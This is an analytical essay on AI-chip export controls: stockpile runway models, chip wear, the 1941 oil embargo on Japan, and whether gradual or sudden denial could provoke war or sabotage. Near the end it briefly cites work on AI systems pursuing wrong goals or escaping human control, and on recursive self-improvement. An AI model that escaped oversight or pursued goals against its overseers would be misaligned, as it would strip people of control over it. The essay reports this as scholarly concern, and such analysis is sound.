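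Because of the square root, a near miss still causes a sizeable drop in use. If output grows by 2.5 a month, only about 6% less than the target needs, use still falls by 20 after two years. The growth condition squares the shortfall, so the shortfall matters more than the stock. Doubling the stock halves the growth required, but halving the shortfall cuts it to a quarter. A coalition that kept selling the target 40 accelerators a month would therefore do more to help the reserve last until output catches up than one that let the target hoard another 1,200 before cutting it off completely.

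Advance notice of a chip ban increases the stock $S$, and limits on chipmaking tools reduce the growth rate $g$. Combining the two is most likely to create a now-or-never incentive, because the target has a long time before its stockpile runs out but little prospect of domestic supply afterward. If the notice also covers tools, though, the target can stockpile those too, as Chinese firms did, and $g$ may rise along with $S$.

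### The same calculation for memory

Round figures for HBM show how demanding the condition can be. They are illustrative, though the stock matches SemiAnalysis's estimate of the Chinese hoard. Suppose a country uses 8 million stacks a year, has 13 million in storage and starts with no domestic output. Without any growth, the stock lasts just over a year and a half. To avoid a fall, output must rise by

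$$\frac{8^2}{2\times 13} \approx 2.5$$

million stacks a year, each year, until it reaches 8 million after three and a quarter years. If it rises by only 2 million a year, the stock runs out after about 2.3 years. Domestic plants are then making 4.5 million stacks a year, and use falls by about 43%.

A late start is worse than slow growth. If domestic output stays at zero for the first year, the country uses up 8 million of its 13 million stacks in that year. Output must then grow by 6.4 million stacks a year to keep supply from falling. China's position was closer to this than to the smooth case, because Huawei had probably used a large part of its stockpile before domestic HBM production had grown much.

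Output growth may also accelerate. SemiAnalysis, whose forecasts Epoch AI uses, expects CXMT to add 25,000 wafers a month of capacity in each of 2026 and 2027, and 45,000 in 2028. Growth concentrated in the later years drains a reserve faster than steady growth to the same level. In the illustration, if output rose with the square of time, it would have to reach 8 million stacks after about 2.4 years instead of 3.25.

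Assuming constant use is also generous. If the country wants to use a million more stacks each year than the year before, its output must grow by 3.5 million a year instead of 2.5 million.

### Falling behind with the same chips

A target can keep its supply steady and still lose ground, because the coalition's computing power keeps growing. If the coalition's total doubles every $T$ months, a fixed stock of chips keeps a share

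$$2^{-t/T}$$

of its relative weight after $t$ months.

In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Its January estimate was a doubling every seven months, but that trend started in 2022 and so included 2023, when additions grew roughly sixfold. The figures cover the whole world, but they are a fair approximation for the coalition because Chinese firms make so little of the total.

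These growth rates are for new capacity, but the formula uses the growth rate of total capacity. If additions keep doubling every nine months, the total will eventually grow at the same pace. Epoch AI estimates that the total grew somewhat faster than that in 2025, when it tripled, a doubling time of about seven and a half months.

With $T$ at nine months, a fixed stock keeps 40% of its relative weight after one year, 16% after two and 6% after three. With $T$ at seven months, it keeps 3% after three years. Seven months may be the better figure for a government that cares most about training very large models, because Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest data centre has doubled at that pace since August 2024. If growth slowed to one doubling a year, the stock would keep 12.5% after three years.

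Raw computing power may understate the decline. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that computing capacity had grown by a factor of 2.6 in a year, while capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks by themselves) had grown by a factor of 4.6. If a stockpile's chips got no better at such tasks, its share of agentic inference capacity would have fallen over that year to 22% of its starting level.

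To see what a reserve changes, suppose the target in the invented case starts with 1,000 accelerators in its data centres and every chip it adds is just as fast. Domestic output stays at 20 a month, and the coalition's total doubles every nine months. The table shows the target's computing power relative to the coalition's, with the starting ratio set to 100%.

| Months after the cutoff | No new chips at all | Stock of 300 | Stock of 1,200 | 100 new chips a month throughout |
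|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 40% | 61% | 87% | 87% |
| 24 | 16% | 28% | 42% | 54% |
| 36 | 6% | 13% | 18% | 29% |

The change is much less abrupt in relative terms. The target's relative weight falls by about 3.5% a month just before the larger stock runs out, and by about 6.7% a month afterwards. An 80% cut in new chips roughly doubles the speed of decline but doesn't cause a sudden drop, because the 2,500 accelerators already installed still work. In the bargaining model, such a gradual shift may not make fighting attractive, unless power depends on having the newest chips for a particular project.

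Even with steady supply, the target would have lost 71% of its relative weight after three years, as the last column shows. Without controls, however, it would probably have increased its purchases along with everyone else. The calculation holds $D$ constant, so it leaves out the loss of the growth that controls would deny the target.

### Ageing and wear

The decline in the table comes entirely from ageing relative to the coalition's growing stock. Chips also wear out and break, which matters even to a government that only wants to keep an existing model running.

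Estimates of how long accelerators last vary widely. Tom's Hardware reported a claim that they last one to two years in typical data-centre use, and three at most. It came from an unnamed specialist at Alphabet, Google's parent company, through an investor's social media account. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, thinks the remark came from a paid interview in which the speaker had a reason to sound confident. He points out that Google says it runs eight-year-old AI chips at full load. He also cites the head of Amazon's cloud business, who said in February 2026 that it had never retired a server with Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020.

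The best public data on chip failure come from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran more than 18,000 graphics processors from 2012 to 2019. Two readings of the data differ greatly. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses an average time to failure of 2.8 years and assumes that 30% of the computing stock wears out each year. Goedecke finds that over 95% of the processors in the best-cooled part of the machine survived for three years.

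Goedecke's figure is at the favourable end because he leaves out the processors that ran hotter. The average lifetime in *GATE* includes units that failed unusually early, whose replacements lasted much longer. It would also be too short if it left out processors still working when Titan closed. The true rate for well-cooled modern chips is probably well below 30% a year, though these chips draw more power than Titan's did and may be less reliable.

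Even at the high rate, wear matters less than ageing in a race with the coalition. Over three years, ageing alone leaves a fixed stock with 6% of its initial relative weight. Continuous wear at 0.3 a year leaves 41% of the chips working, which would reduce that 6% to about 2.5%. With Goedecke's survival rate, the figure would stay close to 6%.

Wear makes a much larger difference to what the target can sustain alone. At a wear rate of 0.3 a year, the 2,500 accelerators in the invented case would be breaking at more than 60 a month when the reserve ran out. Domestic output of 20 a month would replace only about a third of them, and the total would shrink towards 800. At Goedecke's rate, fewer than four a month would break, and the total would keep growing.

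Chips can also be unavailable without being worn out. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, 2025) analysed two and a half years of errors on Delta, a large AI system with several generations of Nvidia chips. It projects that larger systems would need 5% to 20% spare capacity to cover failures. At 20%, a stockpile of 1,200 accelerators would support only 1,000 in continuous use.

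Companies often retire chips long before they break. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) argues that old chips become uneconomic because new ones do far more work with the same electricity. If a data centre can't get more power, its owner earns more by replacing the old chips. The price of renting an H100 fell from a peak of over $8 an hour to about $2.10 by December 2025.

The same question has led to a dispute over company accounts. By 2023, the three largest cloud companies were all depreciating their equipment over six years, according to SiliconANGLE. Fortune (2025) reports that the investor Michael Burry expects large technology companies to understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

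The case for retiring old accelerators assumes that the owner can buy better ones, so it doesn't apply to a state under chip denial. That state will keep running its old accelerators as long as it has the electricity, and scarcity at home will make their output more valuable. Evidence on physical failure is therefore a better guide than rental prices or accounting rules to how fast the state will lose computing capacity.

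### Rationing, software and rented chips

The sudden fall in the invented case is partly the target's own choice, because it keeps using 100 accelerators a month until the warehouse is empty. With 1,200 in storage and constant output, it could instead cut its use by about 2.7 accelerators each month and reach 20 a month after 30 months, with no sudden fall. With 300 in storage, the same approach would take seven and a half months. But the target would then give up chips from the start, when it might still have hoped for new supply. Huawei is rationing in a different way, by saving HBM for only some of its Ascend 950s.

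Better algorithms reduce the number of chips a given task needs. If they halved $D$ to 50 in the invented case, the runway of the larger stock would rise from 15 months to 40, and the growth required would fall from 2.7 a month to about 0.4. Epoch AI expects smaller, cheaper models to match today's best ones quickly, so such gains are plausible. But the coalition can use better algorithms too, so these gains protect the target's existing services more than its relative position. The target may also decide to do more with its chips instead of saving them.

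Rented computing abroad works like extra supply, except that a foreign government can stop it. Suppose the target rents the equivalent of 30 new accelerators a month. Its monthly shortfall then drops from 80 to 50, and a stockpile of 1,200 would last 24 months. If the coalition closes the rental route after a year, 600 are left and the shortfall returns to 80, so the stockpile lasts another seven and a half months instead of the 12 the target expected. Restrictions such as the American rule of November 2026 can therefore bring the deadline forward without reducing the stockpile.

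### When leaders don't know the numbers

Leaders rarely know $S$ or $g$ precisely. Outsiders disagree about how much HBM China had left in 2026, and Epoch AI warns readers not to take its ranges for Huawei's production too literally.

Suppose planners in the invented case think that the stock is between 900 and 1,500 and that output will grow by two to three accelerators a month. Use falls by 53 after about 13 months in the most pessimistic forecast and never falls in the most optimistic. Given that range, the government may reasonably wait to see how its factories perform.

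A government that waits may learn late that its factories are expanding too slowly. Suppose it has 1,200 accelerators in storage and expects monthly output to grow by three each month, which would be enough to avoid any fall in supply. Output instead grows by only one each month. After ten months the factories make 30 accelerators a month instead of the expected 50, and the stock is down to 450. To avoid a fall in supply from there, monthly output would have to grow by more than five each month. If it keeps growing by one, the stock will run out in less than seven months. The government then has much less time to respond than if it had known the true growth rate when the cutoff began.

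## Oil, Japan and the decision for war in 1941

Many records survive from 1941, when Japan's government was deliberating over a shrinking oil reserve. The United States had restricted exports to Japan in steps since 1938. In July 1941 it stopped almost all of them, and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor 19 weeks later. The case includes both gradual and sudden denial, and people who warn that chip controls could lead to war cite it more than any other precedent.

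### Three years of partial limits

Japan had been fighting a full-scale war in China since 1937 and depended on American fuel to do so. The United States supplied about 80% of Japan's oil imports, according to Defense Media Network's *The “Noose Around Japan’s Neck”*. Washington began with a "moral embargo", which asked American firms not to sell aircraft to states that bombed civilians. According to the reference publisher EBSCO, this began in July 1938, and Washington extended it to aluminium, nickel and other aircraft materials in December 1939. On 26 July 1940 Washington began to require licences for aviation gasoline, lubricating oil and heavy scrap steel, and a wider ban on scrap followed that autumn.

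The gasoline rule covered only the highest grades, so Japan bought the grades just below. In March 1941 a British MP complained in Parliament that Japan was extracting aviation fuel from ordinary gasoline. The minister replied that American exports of motor and aviation gasoline to Japan had risen from about 2,500 tons in August 1939 to about 13,000 tons in August 1940 (Hansard, 1941).

Yost, an American official, was also worried. In *The Export of Petroleum Products to Japan*, a State Department memorandum from the spring of 1941, he reported that the department had licensed 9.2 million barrels of gasoline for Japan since the rule began, more than twice what Japan normally imported in a year from all sources. Most of it could fuel aircraft as it was or after simple processing, and many applicants wrote that the Japanese army or navy would use it for aviation. Chinese firms did much the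 same in 2023, when they ordered A800s because those chips fell just below the first chip limits.

Japan received less oil than the department had licensed. By the time of the memorandum, only about 4 million barrels of the gasoline and a quarter of the 22 million barrels of crude had left. Warshipsresearch's *Japanese naval oil storage on 27 June 1941* (2024) summarises a report by the American naval attaché in Tokyo, whose Dutch source put Japan's gasoline use at 940,000 tons a year. At that rate, 4 million barrels would still last about six months.

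Yost proposed recalling the licences and limiting future sales of ordinary gasoline to the 1935–39 average. This cap on deliveries would keep an announcement from setting off a rush. But he wanted to delay most of the steps until Japan's foreign minister was back in Tokyo and Japan had renewed an oil contract with the Dutch East Indies. President Roosevelt was still considering further restrictions in July.

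Japan was also stockpiling other materials. According to the Cabinet Planning Board's *Resources Necessary to be Mobilized for the Execution of War* (1941), Japan made special imports from late 1940, but these fell short of what a war would require because the country lacked gold, ships and storage space. Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union in June 1941 then ended imports from Europe.

Japan probably accumulated less than half of its oil reserve by hoarding under the partial limits. A British estimate from December 1940, which the attaché thought was roughly correct, put the reserve at nearly 10.8 million tons. Licensing had begun only five months earlier, and Japan had been stockpiling strategic materials since about 1936. The phased restrictions gave Japan a reason and an opportunity to add to a reserve it would have had anyway.

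In September 1940 Japan moved into northern Indochina and signed the Tripartite Pact with Germany and Italy. In December the army ordered three divisions to train for the tropics. The American limits may have encouraged these steps but didn't start them. According to the Tokyo war-crimes tribunal's judgment (available on ibiblio), the decisions of mid-1940 reaffirmed a policy that the cabinet had adopted in August 1936. In *Japan's Decision for War*, the US Army historian Louis Morton links the new urgency to Germany's conquest of western Europe, which had left French and Dutch colonies in Asia exposed.

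Japan's forces had long hoped to obtain oil from the Dutch East Indies without fighting, and by March 1941 the navy had completed only an "extremely rough" study of a war with America and Britain, according to ibiblio's *Shift of Emphasis in National Policy*. Japan was still negotiating for oil, but the Dutch refused the concessions it wanted. In June Japan decided to recall its negotiator, according to JACAR, a Japanese government archive. On 2 July, while oil was still arriving from the United States, ministers and military chiefs met before the emperor at an Imperial Conference and chose to advance south even at the risk of war with Britain and America.

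### How a freeze became an embargo

Japanese troops entered southern Indochina on 25 July. The next day Roosevelt froze Japan's assets in the United States, against the advice of his chief of naval operations. The freeze still allowed Japan to buy oil, but only with a licence to pay for each shipment.

The Globalist's *The Day That Lives in Infamy* (2013), an excerpt from a book by David Roll, gives one account of what happened next. Roosevelt intended to keep granting licences because he feared that cutting off the oil would mean war. While he was at a conference at sea and the secretary of state was on holiday, Dean Acheson, an assistant secretary of state who dominated the licensing committee, refused to let Japan pay in dollars. When Roosevelt returned, he let the refusal stand, apparently because he didn't want to look like an appeaser. Miller also holds Acheson responsible in *Bankrupting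 the Enemy*. Lehmann argues in *Keeping Friends Close and Enemies Closer* (2009) that the embargo was deliberate. JACAR dates a public American ban on oil exports to 1 August, which is hard to reconcile with a purely accidental embargo.

Britain and the Dutch government-in-exile joined within days. The Takshashila Institution's *US-Dutch oil embargo and Pearl Harbor* (2025) describes how this closed off the Dutch East Indies. The coalition thus came close to the coordinated action that supporters of a sudden cutoff recommend, though without much planning. Morton writes that the reaction surprised Tokyo and led to an intensive review of Japan's readiness for war.

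### Counting the months

Estimates of how long Japan's fuel would last varied widely. The Dutch source's figures for crude and gasoline together imply that Japan used about half a million tons a month. The first two rows of the table show the estimates of total stocks divided by that rate, without counting Japan's small domestic output.

| Source of estimate | What it covers | How long it would last |
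|---|---|---|
| Dutch source, June 1941 | All stocks, at 6 million tons | 12 months |
| British estimate, December 1940 | All stocks, at 10.8 million tons | 22 months |
| Cabinet Planning Board, July 1941 | Crude oil not yet issued to the forces | 4–6 months |
| Cabinet Planning Board, July 1941 | Aviation gasoline not yet issued to the forces | 1–5 months |
| Admiral Nagano, summer 1941 | Oil for the fleet in wartime | 18 months |
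| Teiichi Suzuki, September 1941 | Liquid fuel | 9–10 months |

Much of the disagreement arises because the estimates cover different things. The Planning Board assumed wartime use and left out fuel that the army and navy already held, and the navy alone had storage for at least 3.3 million tons. But none of the estimates reached two years, so the uncertainty offered little reassurance.

Admiral Osami Nagano, chief of the naval general staff, first used his estimate of the fleet's oil supply to argue for peace. After the freeze, he told the emperor that the fleet had enough oil for a year and a half of war and that he doubted Japan could win a sweeping victory in that time. He recommended leaving the Tripartite Pact and reaching an agreement with Washington. Army leaders disagreed because they thought Japan had enough oil to fight and that leaving the pact might not change American policy.

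By the Imperial Conference of 6 September, Nagano had drawn a different conclusion from the same shortage, that if war was unavoidable, Japan should start it early. In *Explanation by Chief of Naval General Staff Nagano at the Imperial Conference*, Nagano (1941) still hoped for a diplomatic settlement, but warned that oil and other war materials were "being depleted day by day". He also expected American preparations to be so advanced by late 1942 that Japan would find it difficult to oppose them.

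Suzuki (1941), in *Explanation by President of the Planning Board Suzuki at the Imperial Conference*, expected Japan's liquid fuel to run out by June or July 1942, even with strict limits on civilian use. He thought Japan could capture the key points in Southeast Asia in three or four months, start receiving some oil after about six months, and make full use of the area after two years.

On these figures, Japan had to attack by about December 1941 or January 1942, because the reserve would last until June or July 1942 and the first captured oil would take six months to arrive. This is the third mechanism from the case against gradual denial, in which the last chance to act comes well before the reserve is empty. Senior officials also explicitly linked a decision about war to the state of a stockpile, and chip denial so far lacks evidence of this kind.

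Oil wasn't the only reason for choosing December. In late October ministers and military staffs considered waiting until March 1942, and ibiblio's *Conclusions Reached After Study* (1941) records their answers. They thought a delay would help Japan diplomatically, because the Soviet Union and Britain would be weaker in Asia by then, but would rule out an offensive. Air strength in the Philippines, Malaya and the Dutch East Indies had grown by just over 10% in two months, the armies in the Philippines and Malaya were receiving about 4,000 more men a month, and the Soviet Union would find it easier to fight in the north by spring. They therefore recommended war by early December. The study's detailed estimates of fuel and other commodities are missing, so it doesn't show how much oil influenced the decision.

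The deadlines left little time for diplomacy. Under the September decision, Japan would "forthwith decide upon war" if talks showed no prospect of success by early October (*Decision Following the Imperial Conference of September 6, 1941*, translation held by the University of Virginia Law Library). Prime Minister Konoye apparently didn't read this as a commitment to fight, but his war minister, Hideki Tojo, did. In late September, Nagano and the army chief of staff again cited falling supplies and asked for a decision by 15 October. Konoye wanted to give way temporarily on withdrawing troops from China, but Tojo refused, and Konoye resigned.

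Tojo's new government confirmed the basic policy on 5 November and set a deadline of 25 November, later extended to the 29th. One of its two final proposals asked the United States to resume oil supplies in return for a withdrawal from southern Indochina. American officers wanted to respond with a temporary agreement, and one of them, Leonard Gerow, argued in a memorandum that even a short peace would let the United States finish its defences in the Philippines. China protested bitterly, and Washington never made the offer. The October study had already described the Americans as prolonging the talks until they were ready to fight. Gerow's memorandum suggests that this suspicion was partly right, and explains why it would have been hard to persuade Tokyo to accept a short truce.

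### What each view can take from the case

Supporters of gradual denial can point out that Japan kept negotiating and didn't attack the United States during three years of partial limits. It planned for war in earnest only after the oil cutoff. However, the partial limits didn't stop Japan from taking control of Indochina during those years, and the gasoline it could still buy helped to fuel its forces. Its leaders had also accepted the risk of war before the cutoff.

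Opponents of gradual restrictions can point to Japan's oil reserve, without which the navy couldn't have crossed the Pacific and fought for months before captured oil arrived. The reserve's decline also gave both Nagano and Suzuki an argument for an early decision. But most of the reserve probably predates the licensing rules, so the case doesn't show that imposing restrictions in steps created the danger.

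The evidence is also a problem for supporters of a sudden cutoff, because war followed the 1941 cutoff within five months. They can reply that Washington acted too late, after Japan had stockpiled oil, which may be true but is impossible to test. Japan had less fuel and a smaller navy in 1937, and an embargo then might have stopped the war in China or caused a wider war sooner. American officials considered severe economic pressure as early as 1931, but President Hoover rejected it because he thought it would lead to war.

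Japan faced gradual restrictions first and a sudden cutoff later, so comparing the two can't separate the effect of speed from the effects of other changes. After years of restrictions, Japan already had an oil reserve and good reason to distrust Washington. By 1941 Germany had also conquered much of Europe, and the United States was rearming. Japan was using oil every month in its war in China, and a state at peace could have made its reserve last longer.

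The severity of the American terms also mattered. Washington wanted Japan to withdraw from China, which Morton says Japan's military leaders would never accept. The best peace on offer meant giving up four years of conquest, and they might have rejected it even if the oil had run down more slowly.

Japan's leaders were also not typical. In the roundtable by McAllister and colleagues, Benjamin Fordham notes that assassinations had helped select a group of uncompromising men who were willing to start a war that many of them expected to lose. Pro-war fanatics nearly killed Konoye in September 1941. Under Japan's constitution, civilian politicians had no control over defence policy. A different government with the same oil figures might have followed Nagano's first recommendation.

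The case does support a warning about overconfidence. Acheson believed that any rational Japanese would expect an attack on America to end in disaster. The historian Michael Barnhart, interviewed in ChinaTalk's *What the Lead Up to Pearl Harbor Says About US-China Relations Today*, describes this as the prevailing view in the State Department, where officials thought Japan was too economically vulnerable to risk war. *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (Record, 2009) similarly concludes that Americans overestimated how well sanctions would deter Japan and underestimated the role of fear and honour. A coalition could make the same mistake if it relies on its target's weakness to keep the peace.

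### Embargoes without an attack

The 1941 oil embargo on Japan is famous because it was followed by Pearl Harbor and war, so it is a poor guide to how often embargoes lead to war. If, for example, 50 states faced severe embargoes and two of them attacked the states imposing the embargo, the rate would be 4%. Someone who studied only those two wars would find an embargo before each, and might conclude that embargoes are extremely dangerous. Governments also tend to impose harsh embargoes on states that are already aggressive, so some of the wars that follow would have happened anyway.

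The League of Nations imposed sanctions on Italy in November 1935 but left out oil. Britain and France feared that an oil ban would provoke Mussolini into fighting them. Italy took the Ethiopian capital in May 1936, and the League lifted the sanctions that July. The sanctions didn't save Ethiopia, but unlike the oil embargo on Japan, they weren't followed by a wider war. Since nobody tried an oil ban, the case can't show whether Mussolini was bluffing.

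Other embargoes did cut off oil, but the target countries didn't attack their suppliers. In October 1973 Arab producers cut off the United States, which was far stronger than they were. It relied on its own wells and other suppliers until the embargo ended five months later. South Africa lost its main source of crude after the Iranian revolution of 1979. It had stored oil in disused coal mines, made fuel from coal and bought the rest through middlemen. South Africa is the closest of these cases to what supporters of gradual denial hope for, because its reserve gave it time to produce a domestic substitute that worked. Japan's planners, by contrast, saw little hope of producing substitutes quickly.

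*No Deterrence, Just Blowback*, published in Georgetown Security Studies Review after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, applied the Japanese case to Russia. It warned that if Moscow believed collapse was imminent, sanctions might push it to escalate, perhaps even by attacking NATO. Russia has not gone to war with NATO, but its economy hasn't collapsed either, so the warning remains largely untested.

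Scholars also disagree about how far oil explains Pearl Harbor. Karam, Ashford and colleagues (2021), in *Roundtable 13-4*, discuss Emily Meierding's claim that, with one possible exception, oil has never been the primary cause of a war between states. Jeff Colgan, one of the reviewers, replied that oil can be one cause among several, and gave Pearl Harbor as an example. Colgan's standard is more useful for chips, since few people expect a chip shortage to cause a war on its own.

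### Oil and accelerators

In October 2023, the investor Ray Dalio compared chips to oil before the Second World War, saying "Chips is like oil back then" (Pringle, 2023, *Ray Dalio warns Biden’s chip ban is similar to the pre-WW2 oil*). He thought neither the United States nor China wanted a war, and he didn't predict that chip controls alone would start one. He named American support for Taiwan's independence as the breaking point.

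On ChinaTalk, the host Jordan Schneider compared American debates about which grades of gasoline to sell Japan with debates about which generation of chipmaking to allow Huawei. This narrower comparison holds up well because in both cases the rule left a slightly inferior product on sale, and the buyers stocked up on it. Barnhart advised learning how decisions get made inside China.

The analogy is much weaker as a prediction of war. Ships burn oil, so a navy without new supplies eventually stops moving. A chip cutoff leaves China's installed accelerators running and its ships and aircraft able to operate. In September 1941 Suzuki described a country that might soon be unable to defend itself. Chinese officials short of chips face a slower loss, unless they expect AI to decide the military balance within a few years.

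Japan also gained oil through conquest, repairing some of the refineries it captured and restarting the oilfields. A wartime estimate available from History Commons put the East Indies crude that Japan obtained at about 11 million barrels in 1942, with 55 million projected for 1943. In August 1943, tankers were carrying about 1.75 million barrels a month to Japan, according to Financial History (2020), before American submarines cut the route. China couldn't expect a similar return from seizing TSMC's factories, because they depend on foreign supplies.

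The United States pumped more than 60% of the world's oil in 1941, so Japan could capture fuel for itself but couldn't deprive America of it. The situation is nearly reversed for chips, so anyone using the Japanese case to judge the risk to Taiwan should focus more on the motive to cut off American supply than on the hope of capturing factories.

The 1941 embargo was also far broader than any chip control so far. The freeze ended nearly all of Japan's trade with America, Britain and the Dutch colonies. The Planning Board's list of goods that Japan would soon need to replace included nickel, manganese and castor oil. China can still buy and sell most goods, so it has more to lose from a war than Japan had by the autumn of 1941. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, so Chinese leaders would have to consider a far worse outcome than Nagano described to the emperor.

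## How strong the pressure to act is, and what Beijing has done

Nuclear weapons are one reason to doubt that the pace of chip denial matters much. On this view, a state running short of chips has little to gain from attacking a nuclear power, however quickly the shortage comes. If war comes anyway, its main cause will be something else, most likely Taiwan. The evidence for this view comes from research on whether states would fight over advanced AI at all, and none of it compares fast denial with slow.

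### What would make an attack likely

In the RAND working paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) asked whether the race for AGI could lead to preventive attacks. Clark (2025) quotes the study's later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, in the AI newsletter *Import AI 430*. In that version, leaders are more likely to attack if they expect a large shift in power, if force would stop that shift, if they would lose little by using force, and if they think conflict with the rival is inevitable. Conflict here includes the extreme demands a rival might make once it is stronger.

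The pace of chip denial could affect how fast Chinese leaders expect power to shift and whether they see the coalition as bent on conflict. It has much less effect on whether missiles or malware could stop an American AI project, or on how Washington would retaliate.

Burdette and Demelash analysed three scenarios and judged that the absolute probability of war was low. They thought a state was more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. A plausible reason is that a state with AGI knows what it stands to lose and may have new weapons to defend its monopoly, whereas a state trying to stop a rival must act on a forecast.

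This finding is mildly reassuring about the target of chip denial, because the target is the state that would want to prevent a monopoly. It is less reassuring about the coalition, whose leaders might be tempted to attack if the coalition reached AGI first and its rival was catching up. Keeping the rival short of chips could reduce that temptation by making the coalition's lead seem safer.

The pace of denial matters even if war is unlikely. If the chance of an attack is 1% a year under a well-designed schedule and 1.5% under a bad one, the risk over ten years is about 10% under the good schedule and 14% under the bad one. Historians could never detect such a small difference in the record of past embargoes, but between nuclear powers, avoiding the added risk would be worth a lot of effort.

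### Nuclear weapons in the bargaining model

Fearon, whose bargaining model underlies the case for gradual denial, also wrote a chapter on AGI and nuclear deterrence in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and Perry World House. He doubts that AGI would let a state destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons in one strike or build a perfect defence against them. The attacker couldn't test such a complex operation in realistic conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep its control systems off computer networks. So even a state with an enormous economic and conventional military lead couldn't safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. He worries more that AGI will help small groups make weapons of mass destruction.

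In Powell's version of the bargaining model, the shift in odds needed to make a very patient state fight is $d/(1-d)$, where $d$ is the share of all future benefits that war destroys. If war destroys a fifth of them, the threshold is 25 percentage points. If it destroys half, the threshold is 100 points, so no shift in power could justify a war, however sudden. If leaders are certain that war would be that destructive, the pace of chip denial can't change whether they fight.

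However, leaders usually face a risk of nuclear war, not a certainty. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that the United States ran this risk in the Cuban missile crisis, and think a state might run it again if the alternative was letting a rival gain a decisive advantage. Suppose leaders think an attack has a 10% chance of becoming a nuclear war that destroys 80% of future benefits, and that the attack would destroy 5% if it did not escalate. The expected loss is 12.5%, and the threshold falls to about 14 points. Nuclear weapons therefore provide much less protection against a limited attack that leaders believe they can control.

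### What leaders would have to believe

Karl Mueller, another contributor to the Kreps and colleagues volume, stresses that leaders act on what they believe about AGI, whatever its real capabilities. Even if Fearon is right that a disarming strike is impossible, a government could still attack because it feared one. The RAND study, as Clark quotes it, finds the danger highest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect the change to be rapid and the leading state's advantage to last. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a state that is behind can expect to catch up, so it has less reason to use force.

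The bargaining model can include such beliefs. Suppose AGI would raise the coalition's chance of winning a war by 40 percentage points, and everyone will know within a year whether it is coming. If the target's leaders think AGI is 20% likely, they expect a shift of 8 points, far below the 25-point threshold. If they think it is 70% likely, with the same hardware and export rules, they expect a shift of 28 points and the model predicts an attack.

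The incentive for war depends on believing both that advanced AI will be militarily decisive and that it will come soon. A government that sees AI mainly as a tool for factories and offices will treat a chip shortage as an industrial problem, even if its stockpile is about to run out.

Chinese leaders don't clearly hold either belief. Rendall and colleagues write that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more likely than those in the United States to doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues also expect policymakers in general to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while they have no experience of it.

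This protection may not last, because beliefs can change faster than factories or export rules. According to Rendall and colleagues, the use of AI coding agents to build AI is arguably an early stage of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems repeatedly speed up their own improvement. They think a state would be especially likely to risk war if a rival's AI were visibly going through one. Beijing might therefore be sceptical when a coalition chooses a five-year schedule but alarmed by the third year.

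Stronger beliefs about AI don't necessarily make leaders more aggressive. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) extended a game-theoretic model of the race to include risks such as misuse and AI systems that pursue the wrong goals, and suggests that these risks could create conditions for cooperation. A government that thinks superintelligence could escape everyone's control has a reason to want limits on its own projects as well as its rival's.

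### Sabotage is likelier than war

Analysts can rate the risk of war as low and still rate the risk of sabotage as much higher. Delaney, a researcher at the think tank IAPS, examined the argument that great powers will attack one another's AI projects to stop any of them from reaching superintelligence alone. He divided it into three claims and gave each a rough probability, assuming the earlier ones hold.

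| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the US alone develops superintelligence | 70% |
| China then attacks US AI projects and delays them by at least six months | 60% |
| The US backs down instead of risking a world war | 60% |

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 25% for a world in which threats or attacks hold back American AI. The first two alone give 42% for effective Chinese sabotage. This is consistent with the RAND finding, because Delaney's list of attacks starts with malware and hired criminals who cut cables, and he thinks each more violent option is much less likely. These are one person's judgements, and the result is sensitive to them. If Chinese scepticism about language models reduced the first figure to 40%, the total would fall to 14%.

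Delaney suggests that China may not attack if it believes it can follow closely behind the United States, perhaps by stealing trained models. But he adds that a shortage of computing power could keep China from competing even with the same models. Chip denial makes that shortage worse, so it weakens one of China's reasons to hold back, whether the coalition imposes it suddenly or gradually.

Sabotage can also be a substitute for a stockpile. If the coalition's computing power doubles every nine months, halting its growth for six months would help the target's relative position as much as adding

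$$2^{6/9} - 1 \approx 59\%$$

to the target's own installed chips. No realistic attack would halt all growth for that long, but even a partial delay could be worth more than the remaining stock of memory.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) makes a more alarming forecast, that a state project to build superintelligence would probably provoke rivals to threaten or use military force, with data centres and chip factories as possible targets. Delaney lists as a reason for doubt that such a response would be far outside accepted practice. That practice has since changed somewhat. In March 2026 Iranian drones struck Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, according to *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn’t Ready* (Balents, 2026). However, Iran was retaliating during a war that had already begun, not trying to prevent a rival from developing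 AGI, so the strikes are better evidence of what states will target in a war than of why they start one.

A declining state could also increase the danger without attacking anyone. Rendall and colleagues suggest that automated nuclear launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a partial precedent. Such a step would be quiet and cheap, and neither the RAND estimate nor Delaney's would include it.

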